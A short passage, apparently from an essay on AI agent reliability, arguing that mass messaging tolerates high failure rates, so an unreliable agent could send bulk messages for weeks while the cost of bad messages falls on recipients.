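Mass messaging, at the other extreme, tolerates a high failure rate. If an agent sends 100,000 messages and half are garbled or never arrive, 50,000 still get through. The sender doesn't need to undo the failures or even know which messages failed. An agent far too unreliable to handle one company's payroll could do this for weeks. Most of the harm from bad messages falls on the people who receive them, so the sender has little reason to check.
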